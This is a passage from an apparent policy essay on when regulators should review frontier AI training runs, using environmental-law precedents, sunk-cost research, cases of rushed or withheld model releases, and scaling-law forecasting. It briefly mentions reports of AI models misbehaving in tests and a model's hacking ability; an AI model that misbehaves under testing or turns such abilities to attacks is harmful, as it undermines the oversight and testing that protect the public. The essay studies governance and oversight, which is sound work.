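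The simplest kind of irretrievable commitment is a sunk cost, which is money that no later decision can recover. The court in *Calvert Cliffs* feared that a regulator would hesitate to order expensive changes to a plant that a utility had already paid for.

Another is the loss of *options*. An option is lost when nobody can choose it in practice, because of a contract, a legal right someone has acquired, or the number of people who now rely on the existing arrangement. The oil lease cases depended on this, since the government had sold its power to forbid drilling.

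The last is *risk* that nobody can undo. If a thief copies a model's weights, deleting the developer's own copies makes no one safer. NEPA cases contain few parallels. The closest is perhaps radioactive waste, which remains dangerous after the plant that produced it closes.

Each of these losses can occur without the others. A developer can lose $100 million on a run that produces a useless model without giving up any option or creating any danger. A thief can copy a dangerous model without costing the developer anything at the time. The table applies all three meanings to the main steps in a model's life cycle.

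| Step | Money nobody can recover | Options lost | Risk nobody can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and power contracts | Very large, less whatever the developer can get by reselling the capacity | Few. The contracts do not say which model to train | None from the model, which does not exist yet |
| Cluster construction | Very large, less the value of the cluster for other work | Few | None from the model |
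| Launch of the run | Little on the first day, then more every day | Some. Changing the design or data now means starting again | None at the moment of launch |
| Existence of the weights | The full cost of the run | Few. The developer can still shelve or delete the model | Possible from now on, because someone could copy the weights |
| Internal use | Little more | Some, as staff and later projects come to rely on the model | Some. Its actions and outputs remain after the developer withdraws it |
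| Release through a service | The cost of marketing and customer support | More, as customers build products on the model | Some. The developer can cut off access but cannot undo past use |
| Publication of the weights | Little more | Withdrawal is no longer possible | Complete |

### From contracts to publication

The developer commits the most money when it signs for chips and power, so a test based only on money would require review then. Renting the chips for a run as large as Grok 4's would cost only 1% to 3% of the typical up-front price of a gigawatt data centre. But there is almost nothing to review at signing, because the developer may not have chosen the model's size or data, and chip technology and training methods may change before the site is ready. The Supreme Court objected in Kleppe that nobody can analyse a plan that does not exist, and the same objection would apply to a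 review this early.

Spending the money also commits the developer to less than it seems. A half-built reactor is useful only as a reactor, but a developer can use a cluster to serve customers, run experiments or train a different model, or rent out the chips. If a regulator refused one particular run, the developer would lose whatever that run would have earned beyond the next best use of the chips, not the price of the cluster. The loss would be larger if the refusal came at the last minute and the chips stood idle.

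Contracts matter more for a company's whole programme than for a single run. The D.C. Circuit counted yearly spending on breeder reactors as an irretrievable commitment partly because it slowed work on rival designs. A developer that has promised to pay for many years of computing power has a similar reason to keep training large models, whatever happens to any one of them. That would support an occasional public review of the company's overall plans, but it does not show that a contract for chips commits anyone to a particular run.

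Very little becomes irretrievable at the launch, although it is the most obvious place for a deadline because it is a definite event and nothing dangerous exists beforehand. The invented 70-day run described earlier would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million a day, and the developer could stop it at any time and lose only what it had already spent. Hardware faults interrupt long runs anyway, and developers restart them from the last saved copy of the weights. But a reviewer who wanted dangerous material left out of the data would have to object before the launch, because objecting a month later would mean asking the developer to throw away a month's work.

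A more important change occurs when the weights first make up a capable model, which can happen well before the run ends. From then on, the amount of risk depends on the developer's security, because a thief could copy the weights and nobody could recover the stolen copy. This is true even if the developer never releases the model. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, so a complete copy fits on an ordinary portable drive. The other steps in the table happen because the developer chooses them, but a theft can happen without the developer knowing.

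Internal use adds a less visible kind of commitment. Staff may use an unreleased model to write the company's software or to produce training data for the next model. If they later discover a serious flaw and delete the model, the software and data remain, and someone has to find out what the flaw affected. If the model can act on other computer systems, its mistakes may also have effects outside the company. A developer can limit these effects by restricting what the model may do and keeping records of what it did, so the commitment depends partly on how staff use the model.

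When a developer releases a model through a service, it keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can still add safeguards, block individual users or withdraw the model. But customers build products around the model, so withdrawing it becomes more disruptive over time, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Even after a withdrawal, users keep the answers they received, and rivals may have trained their own models on them.

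Publishing the weights is the only deliberate step that is strictly irretrievable. Anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and pass them on, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If a law allowed only one review, solely to prevent irreversible risk from the developer's own choices, that review should come before publication. It would not cover theft or internal use.

### A run that stops halfway

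Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model stops the run after 35 days and deletes the weights. It has spent between $63 million and $126 million on computing power and has nothing to sell. Half of the run was therefore an irretrievable commitment, if we judge by the money spent.

The developer keeps nearly all of its options, because it still has the cluster, the data and the code and can start again with a different design. It has also learned how the model's performance changed over 35 days, which may be worth a good part of the cost. If a regulator had ordered the halt, the developer would have suffered a real loss but saved the cost of the second half of the run.

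The effect on risk is harder to establish. At the halfway point, training has used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, so the model may already be quite capable. Deletion removes the danger only if it covers every saved copy and nobody took one earlier. The developer can check its own storage and access records. An outside authority would have more difficulty, because it can confirm that a particular file is gone but cannot prove that no other copy exists. If the run produced a new training method, employees will still remember it after the weights are deleted.

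So a launched run is reversible for as long as the developer controls every copy of the weights. This weakens the case for treating the launch as a point of no return. It also gives more reason to check security before the launch, because a company that cannot say who had access to its saved copies cannot show that a halt worked.

### A model with no single launch

A second developer starts with a pretrained model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and improves it over a year in ten rounds of post-training. Each round uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.3 × 10^26. No single run exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a rule that counts runs separately would never apply. If the rule adds the runs together, the duty begins when the fifth round starts, although that round may otherwise resemble the fourth.

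Courts faced the same difficulty with highways. Officials in San Antonio had divided an expressway into three parts, the middle one crossing park land. *Appropriate Scope of an Environmental Impact Statement* recounts how the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, objected that building the two ends would "make destruction of further parklands inevitable". The case arose under a transport law, but courts applied its reasoning to NEPA disputes and began to ask whether a section of road would be useful by itself. If so, officials could study it separately.

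This test became less helpful when judges applied it to other kinds of project. The Fifth Circuit allowed a separate study of the Wallisville Dam in Texas, which was part of a much larger scheme for the Trinity River, because the dam also had local uses. *Appropriate Scope of an Environmental Impact Statement* suggests that the test is either unpredictable or so generous that agencies will seldom fail it.

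The second developer would pass easily. Each round produces a model it could sell, so each is useful by itself. No round makes the next one inevitable, as the ends of the expressway did, because the developer can stop or return to an earlier version. By the tests of money and options, the developer never makes a large commitment after pretraining. It may still produce a dangerous model, perhaps in the seventh round, and nobody would know until someone tested it.

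After pretraining, no single moment counts as "before training", so a deadline tied to the launch does not work. The D.C. Circuit's suggestion for the breeder programme fits better. The developer could reconsider at fixed intervals whether a review was due, and give written reasons if it decided to wait. A legislature could also require a new assessment whenever the total compute or the model's test results rose by a set amount. Under either method, the model can change between assessments, and more frequent assessments mean more work for everyone involved.

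### How far the NEPA analogy goes

The cases apply best to forecasts. The Atomic Energy Commission could not tell Congress how many breeder reactors the country would have in 2000 and then tell a court that nobody could foresee their effects. Similarly, a developer that gives investors forecasts of what its next model will do should be able to give a regulator a written forecast of the model's dangers. The forecast of dangers may be less reliable, though. The Commission could multiply the waste from one reactor by the expected number of reactors. AI models have no equivalent unit of harm, so a developer may know that a model will be better at programming without knowing how much more useful it will be to a criminal.

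The lease cases also suggest that the timing of a review should depend on what the government can still refuse after the launch. If a regulator can stop a run, restrict internal use and forbid release, allowing the launch commits the government to very little, and most of the review can wait until there is a model to test. If the regulator can only refuse the launch, allowing the run is like selling an oil lease without the protective clause, and the full study has to come first. A legislature therefore can't sensibly schedule the review until it has decided which powers the regulator will have after the launch.

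The analogy to oil drilling fails because model weights can be stolen. In Conner and Peterson, a government that kept its veto was safe, because no company could drill without occupying the land. A veto over AI releases does not stop someone who already has a copy of the weights. Before a theft, a training run is easier to reverse than a reactor, because the developer can delete the weights in minutes. After a theft, it is harder to reverse, because a government can at least shut a reactor down and guard its waste. The parts of a review therefore have different deadlines. Tests of the model's abilities can wait until there are saved copies of the weights to test, if the regulator can still act on the results. The assessment of the developer's security has to come earlier, because the protection must be in place before there are weights worth stealing.

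## How money already spent builds pressure to release a model

The concern in Calvert Cliffs about money already spent also applies to AI. Once a developer has paid for a training run, the developer and any regulator may find it harder to keep the model off the market. They may mistakenly treat the money already spent as a reason to go ahead. The spending may also have changed which decision is best, so that going ahead is not a mistake. Or the organisation may have built so many plans and promises around the model that it can't easily stop, whatever the run cost. A review before training would help more with some of these problems than with others.

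### The sunk-cost error

In standard economics, a sunk cost should not affect later decisions. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) tested whether people follow this rule.

In an experiment by Arkes and Blumer, students imagined running an airline. Some read that the company had invested $10 million in developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of these 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Other students read that an employee had suggested spending the company's last $1 million of research funds on such a plane, when the rival's plane was already on sale. Only 10 of 60 agreed. These students may have expected a $1 million plane to be shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a budget of $10 million, and again 10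 of 60 agreed.

Students who imagined they had already spent the money also thought the plane more likely to succeed. On average, they gave it a 41% chance, compared with 34% in the other group. A developer with the same bias might overestimate a model's prospects. It might also underestimate the model's dangers, but Arkes and Blumer did not ask about dangers.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a test with real money. The ticket office at Ohio University's theatre randomly charged the first 60 season-ticket buyers the full $15, $2 less or $7 less. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who bought as couples. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly in the second half. The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because each group had fewer than twenty people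 and the differences were significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. The larger discount also had no more effect than the smaller one.

In 1976 Barry Staw, who studied decisions in organisations, asked whether it matters who made the original choice. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) describe his experiment in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. Participants read about a company with falling income that had $10 million to invest in either its consumer or its industrial products. Some chose the product line themselves, and others read that someone else had chosen it. They all then saw five years of results, either good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Staw's participants gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

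Białek and colleagues used the same story with 365 Polish speakers, 1.5 times the size of Staw's sample, and found no such effect. People gave more to whichever line was doing better. Unlike Staw, the replication did not ask people to justify their first choice in writing, which may have made them feel less responsible for it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw.

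Replications of other sunk-cost experiments have also had mixed results. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reproduced two of three studies from 1996 on people's dislike of waste. FORRT's *Sunk-Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* reports that a researcher tried three times to reproduce a 2009 finding about wasted effort and failed each time. Białek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the same people showed the effect in hypothetical stories and the opposite effect in their actual behaviour.

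*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports one of the cleaner results. Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was plainly better. Twenty-three percent kept the worse one, and ordinary attachment to things people own explained only about a third of this, so the sunk cost error is real, although most participants did not make it.

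None of these experiments involved a company deciding whether to sell a dangerous product. The imaginary plane was also a commercial failure, whereas a finished frontier model usually has eager customers, which gives its developer a reason to release it regardless of what has already been spent.

### A different answer without a mistake

Let B be the benefit of releasing a model, H the expected harm and C the cost of training. Before training, the project is worthwhile if B − H > C. After training, nobody can recover C, so releasing the model is worthwhile if B > H. Some models are therefore worth releasing once they are trained, even though they were not worth training.

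Suppose C is $250 million, close to the top estimate for the 70-day run described earlier. The developer expects a benefit of $800 million and a harm of $400 million. That leaves $150 million after the cost of training, so it starts the run. The finished model turns out to have a benefit of only $500 million. Had the developer known this, it would not have started. But releasing the model now gains $100 million and shelving it gains nothing, so release is the right decision. Releasing it reduces the loss on the whole project from $250 million to $150 million.

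An accurate forecast would have prevented the conflict, because any project that passes the test before training also passes the test after it. The money already spent changes the answer only when the model turns out worse than expected or when nobody did the calculation before the run.

Now suppose the total expected harm is $600 million, but the developer ignores half of it because that half would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. The table shows the results in millions of dollars once the model exists.

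| Case | B | True H | H the developer counts | Would it have trained the model, knowing this? | Will it release the model? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm below benefit, all counted | 500 | 400 | 400 | No, 150 short | Yes, gains 100 | Yes |
| Harm above benefit, all counted | 500 | 600 | 600 | No, 350 short | No, loses 100 | No |
| Harm above benefit, half counted | 500 | 600 | 300 | No, 50 short | Yes, expects to gain 200 | No |

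Release is a mistake only in the bottom row, and it happens because the developer ignored $300 million of harm. A public reviewer who overlooked half the harm would make the same mistake, but one who counted all of it would refuse this model however much the run had cost. A developer might also overstate B, for example by counting customers taken from a rival as a benefit to society, which would have the same effect as understating H. Or it might understate B, since users often get more value from a product than they pay for it.

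Before the run, the cost of training provides some margin of safety. If u is the harm the developer overlooks, it will start a run that leads to a harmful release only if u > (H − B) + C, but once the model exists, u > H − B is enough for it to release the model. In the bottom row, u is 300. That is too low for the developer to start the run based on these figures, which would require u above 350, but high enough for it to release the finished model, which requires only u above 100.

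Late review can also do harm when nobody commits the sunk-cost error. Suppose that removing dangerous material from the training data would cost $10 million before the run and reduce the expected harm by $200 million. Any sensible reviewer would ask for it. After the run, the same change would require another run at $250 million, which is more than the harm it would prevent. The reviewer would then be right to let the original model out, but society would be $190 million worse off than if someone had raised the matter earlier. This is a better reason for early review than the sunk-cost error, because it doesn't assume that anyone is irrational. It applies only to flaws that a reviewer could have spotted before there was a model to test and that the developer can't fix cheaply in post-training.

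### Douglas, Breyer and the half-finished project

Well before psychologists ran these experiments, judges had argued that organisations find it hard to abandon what they have started. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), made the point about a nuclear reactor in Michigan, near a large city. The Atomic Energy Commission had given a company a provisional permit to build it. The commission found "reasonable assurance" that the reactor could run safely, but also said that nobody had positively established this. Further research was supposed to settle the question before the plant started up.

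Labour unions challenged the permit and won in the appeals court, which thought it highly probable that a company with a construction permit would end up with an operating licence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision. The majority said that the company was building "at its own risk" and might lose everything it had spent. The Commission could not legally consider the investment when it decided on the licence, and the majority would not assume that the Commission would ignore the law. The company would also still face a full hazards report, public hearings and a gradual increase in power with a hearing at each step.

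Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought this failed to account for how agencies behave. He wrote that once a company had invested millions, momentum would be on its side, both because people want to salvage an investment and because "[n]o agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He quoted Senator Hubert Humphrey, who had warned in 1954 that permission to build would put the Commission under considerable pressure to grant the licence, "and justifiably so".

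The majority's answer deals with the sunk-cost error fairly well. A regulator can tell its staff to ignore the money, and a court can strike down a decision that openly relies on it. But officials who want to avoid embarrassment won't record that as a reason. Douglas's argument is also a problem for proposals to require AI developers to get approval before training. A regulator that approves a run has endorsed the project and may later be reluctant to admit a mistake, while one that is only notified of the run has less to defend.

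The Michigan plant got its licence, as Douglas had predicted. This doesn't prove his explanation, since the Atomic Energy Commission may honestly have concluded that the plant met its standards. In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and two fuel assemblies began to melt. Operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal release occurred, according to *Fermi*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the plant. The plant restarted almost four years later, and in 1972 its owner decided to close it permanently.

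In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, turned a similar idea into a legal rule. Maine wanted to build a cargo terminal on uninhabited Sears Island. The Sierra Club and three federal agencies thought the environmental impact statement was inadequate. For example, it put the wild land to be cleared at 50 acres, when the true figure was 124. The trial judge refused to halt the work during the lawsuit, reasoning that the builders could remove the causeway to the island and restore the habitat if they lost.

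Breyer replied that removing the causeway would not undo the harm. If work continued, officials and companies would make plans that assumed the terminal would exist, in what his court had earlier called a "chain of bureaucratic commitment". A new study might then lead to a new decision, but the outcome was much less likely to change. Officials are less willing to tear down an almost finished project than one that has barely begun, so building before a proper study increases the risk to the environment. Breyer told the trial judge to weigh this risk against the others rather than halt the work automatically. The judge then stopped the work, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989).

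Neither judge cited data on the reluctance to tear down finished work, which Breyer called a "practical fact". *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) has since provided some experimental support. In experiments with 3,888 people, it found that people place more trust in decision makers who stick with a failing plan. An executive might therefore have a personal reason to continue with a model even when cancelling it would be better for the company and everyone else, because cancelling could lose them the confidence of staff and investors.

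### Shoreham

In 1981, a nuclear industry executive described how to exploit the pressure created by money already spent. Arkes and Blumer quote him as saying that the trick was to start building plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". He turned out to be wrong about the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, which was under construction at the time.

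Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, studied how the Long Island Lighting Company kept going with its Shoreham nuclear plant for so long. The company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million, which rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years. In 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that nobody could safely evacuate the area after an accident, according to Newsday, but the company finished the plant a year later. Governor Mario Cuomo refused to approve its evacuation plan, and in 1989 he and the company agreed to close Shoreham permanently. The plant had run at 5% power in tests, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham*, but it never operated commercially.

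A government can therefore stop a finished project that has cost billions. But in this case the federal regulator had given its approval. *Best of the Nuclear Power Boondoggles*, published by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group that opposes nuclear power, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the plant a full licence on 21 April 1989, about two months before the shutdown. The opposition came from the county and the state, which had not put their own money into the plant and whose residents would have been in danger. The company was also unpopular for other reasons, including power cuts of up to two weeks after a storm in 1985, according to Long Island Press.

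Newsday reports that the agreement to close the Shoreham plant made electricity customers pay most of its cost. Without that arrangement, the company would have had much more reason to fight the closure. A government that wanted the power to block the release of finished AI models might face similar demands for compensation, although a training run costs far less than Shoreham did.

Shoreham is a single, extreme case, so it can't show how often the pressure from money already spent prevails. It does suggest that an authority with its own veto and no part in the original decision is more likely to resist that pressure than one that has been approving the project in stages for years.

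### Rushed tests and withheld models

Direct evidence from AI companies is mostly anecdotal. The best-known case is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, which was the company's first major chance to use its recently adopted framework for testing dangerous capabilities. Testers fit the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, the Sun Journal reported. Many employees were dismayed, although they had expected the model to pass. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said that the tests had been rushed to meet the launch date and that the company was rethinking its approach, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

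In 2025, people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough. Windows Central reported that testers had spent up to six months on GPT-4 and now had much less time. One source explained that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster."

In both cases people blamed a launch date or customer demand, and nobody mentioned the cost of the run. This is only weak evidence against the sunk-cost explanation, since employees might not notice the bias or might think it too obvious to mention. A fixed launch date is also a small example of Breyer's chain of commitment, because marketing staff and business partners plan around it. Both reports described rushed testing, but neither alleged that a model was released after failing its tests.

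In the clearest cases from 2026, developers held models back. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's tests and risks, that a large increase in capabilities had led it not to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. The reason was the model's hacking ability. hugobowne's *Overview*, an independent summary, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of attempts to exploit flaws in a version of the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It also says that Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic chose not to sell the model widely even though it had already paid for training and many customers would have wanted it.

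But a model withheld from the public can still be valuable. The partners could use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could apply what it learned from the model to later ones. In the terms used above, a restricted release keeps part of B and removes a larger part of H. Later in 2026, Anthropic released another model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to a small number of trusted partners. *Behold Mythos!* gives Fable 5's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. So the company soon found a way to sell highly capable models to the public. That may be a good outcome if the safeguards work, but it makes the case less like Shoreham, where the owner never got a commercial product.

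The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 and said it was strengthening its security. The announcement followed several weeks of disclosures about AI models misbehaving in tests, and came a day after a US senator wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding information about their security practices. Outside pressure may have influenced the delay as much as the company's own judgement. Either way, OpenAI postponed the revenue from a major model it had already paid for.

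These examples disprove the strongest version of the argument, that developers always release what they have paid to train. But they are weak evidence of how often the pressure leads to a release, because companies have more reason to publicise a responsible decision than a hasty one.

### Whether one run costs enough to matter

A critic could object that a single run now costs too little to influence a large developer's release decisions. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Anthropic's bill for computing power in the first half of 2026 was roughly 35 to 70 times the cost of the hypothetical 70-day run. On this view, companies release models because they want the revenue and fear their rivals, and would do so even if training were free.

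If a flagship model is worth $5 billion, having already spent $250 million on training changes the decision only when the expected harm is between $4.75 billion and $5 billion. Above that range, the developer should shelve the model, and below it, the project was worth doing from the start. Delay, however, is expensive. If the $5 billion would arrive evenly over a year, each month's delay postpones about $417 million, which the developer may never earn if rivals release a better model in the meantime.

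*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for making developers get approval before training, lists several reasons companies might be careless: intense competition, ineffective corporate governance, and risks that spread widely while the rewards go to a few. The last of these is a reason to expect developers to undercount H. Even this detailed proposal doesn't rely on sunk costs to explain carelessness.

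The objection is weaker for a company's spending as a whole. Anthropic, for example, has to pay for its long-term computing contracts whatever happens to one model. If a company can easily pay, those commitments shouldn't affect its decision about a particular release. If it might run out of cash, they could matter a great deal. It would need revenue soon, and its owners can lose no more than they have invested, even if the release causes far more harm than that. But a review just before a training run comes too late to remove this pressure, because the company signed the contracts long before.

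Pressure to release a model can also come from people's personal stake in it, not just its cost to the company. A run that takes up 2% of the budget may be a research team's main achievement of the year, and the executive who approved it may feel responsible for the result. Staw's original experiment suggests that this sense of responsibility adds to the pressure, but the failed replication makes it unsafe to rely on. A company could reduce this risk by having people who did not work on the model decide whether to release it, which would help whenever the review took place.

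### Evidence that would separate the causes

Arkes and Blumer could isolate the effect of money because they set the theatre prices at random. Nobody will assign training costs at random, but hardware faults or a rise in chip rental prices can have roughly the same effect, making one run much more expensive than another without making the model any better. If developers released the more expensive models more readily, despite similar test results and expected revenue, that would be good evidence of a sunk-cost error, whereas if cost made no difference, the critic would be right.

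If competition adds to the pressure to release, companies should shorten their tests after a rival announces a launch, and do so just as much for cheap models as for expensive ones. A researcher with internal schedules could check this. Momentum should grow with public commitments, so companies should delay less often once they have promised customers a date, even if no rival is close.

Reviewers can examine undercounted harm more easily if developers write down their estimates of harm before the run and again before release. Reviewers could check whose losses the estimates include and compare the estimates with what happens later. They could also ask people who took no part in the project to assess the same test results. If these assessors consistently saw more danger than the people who approved the run, personal commitment would be a likely cause. If both groups overlooked the same harm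 to outsiders, the problem would be which harms the company counts.

All of these comparisons require a list of large training runs that includes unreleased models. Outsiders usually learn that a model exists when its developer releases it or says it is withholding the model. If developers had to notify an authority of every large run and later report what became of each model, those reports could supply the missing cases.

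## How well a model's capabilities can be predicted before it is trained

A reliable forecast of a model's benefits and harms before a large run starts would remove most of the conflict over money already spent. AI developers can predict the model's average error on ordinary text very accurately in advance, but they are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do, which matters far more to a reviewer.

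### The loss formula

During pretraining, a model reads text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. The loss is the average of these errors. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect predictions would give a loss of zero.

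A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the model's size, data or compute. A widely used version comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study by the AI company DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would still have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

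Researchers find the five constants by training many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then choosing the values that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The table applies these values to the invented 70-day run described earlier and to a rehearsal model that uses a ten-thousandth of that run's compute.

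| | Rehearsal model | Planned model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 5 billion | 500 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 400 billion | 40 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| A/N^a | 0.205 | 0.043 |
| B/D^b | 0.232 | 0.064 |
| Predicted loss (L) | 2.127 | 1.797 |

With ten thousand times more compute, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 12% to about 17%.

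The predicted loss is sensitive to the formula's constants. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from one of the DeepMind study's charts and fitted the formula again. Their constants give nearly the same loss as the original ones for the rehearsal model, 2.14. For the planned model they give 1.88, which differs from the original prediction by 0.08, a quarter of the improvement expected from the larger run. A developer can get a more accurate prediction by fitting the formula to its own data and methods.

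OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code using a formula based only on compute. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company based the prediction on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very close. OpenAI made it shortly after the training run started but used no results from the run, so it could have made the same prediction before the run began.

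OpenAI also predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for one group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI warned that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

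### Why a low loss reveals little about abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous ability may affect predictions for very little of that text. Suppose one token in 10,000 relates to finding flaws in software. If a larger model gave those tokens 2.7 times the probability that a smaller model did, this would lower its overall loss by only 0.0001. The two fits above differ by about 800 times that amount.

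Loss is somewhat correlated with ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size and design. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in task performance. These findings are in some tension. Either way, developers usually change their data from one model to the next, so a reviewer can't assume that the relation between loss and ability in earlier models will hold for a new one.

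### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described many tasks on which models seemed to improve suddenly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero on three-digit addition until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appear this way, a developer could test all its smaller rehearsal models, find no dangerous abilities, and still train a large model that has them.

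Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer, the expected score is p^10. Raising p from 50% to 80% lifts the score from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it to 95% lifts the score to 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into smooth curves. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring methods that gave little or no credit for near misses.

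This is only partly reassuring, because real harm can also be all or nothing. An attack on a computer network that fails at the last step may achieve very little. But if a developer can measure p in small models and predict how it will grow, it can calculate when the score will jump. OpenAI did something similar when it extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate on HumanEval. The method fails when the small models never succeed, because then there is nothing to measure.

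The way a test is scored does not explain every sudden improvement. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that some may be real changes that occur when the loss falls below a certain level. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that better metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains in more detail why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong option 8%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 20% but one wrong option 25%, so it answers incorrectly. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change, and they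 change much less regularly. Across five families of models and twelve tests, each step in turning the model's raw probabilities into a score weakened the relation with compute.

### How often task forecasts work

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used an earlier study's results on 46 tasks to count how often task scores follow a predictable trend. For 18 tasks (39%), the score formed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

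Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used, and found clearly different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the scores of one team's models improved smoothly while the other's rose and fell, perhaps because the teams used different numbers of answer choices. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text could change which of two training datasets looked better.

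The 39% probably understates what a careful developer can do. Lourie and colleagues reused other people's experiments, many of them with small models, and a task that fails their straight-line test may still follow some other curve. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties*, Meta forecast a multiple-choice score for its Llama 3 model by predicting the probability of the correct answer from compute, then using an S-shaped curve to convert that probability into a score. The paper itself predicts scores directly from compute, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes such extrapolations as reliable when developers control the conditions. It is less clear how to apply the two-step method to tasks such as writing working code, which have no fixed list of answers.

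An outside reviewer would have less information than the developer. Owen, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), measured the error of forecasts that used only compute and the scores of existing models. For a tenfold increase in compute, the forecast of an average over many tasks was off by about 6 percentage points. Forecasts for individual tasks, which are more relevant to a reviewer worried about one particular ability, were off by about 18 points.

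### Gains from reinforcement learning

All these forecasts concern pretraining, but developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning and the ability to act on computer systems. According to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for this phase on its o3 model as on o1. Khatri and colleagues fitted its results with an S-shaped curve:

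R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

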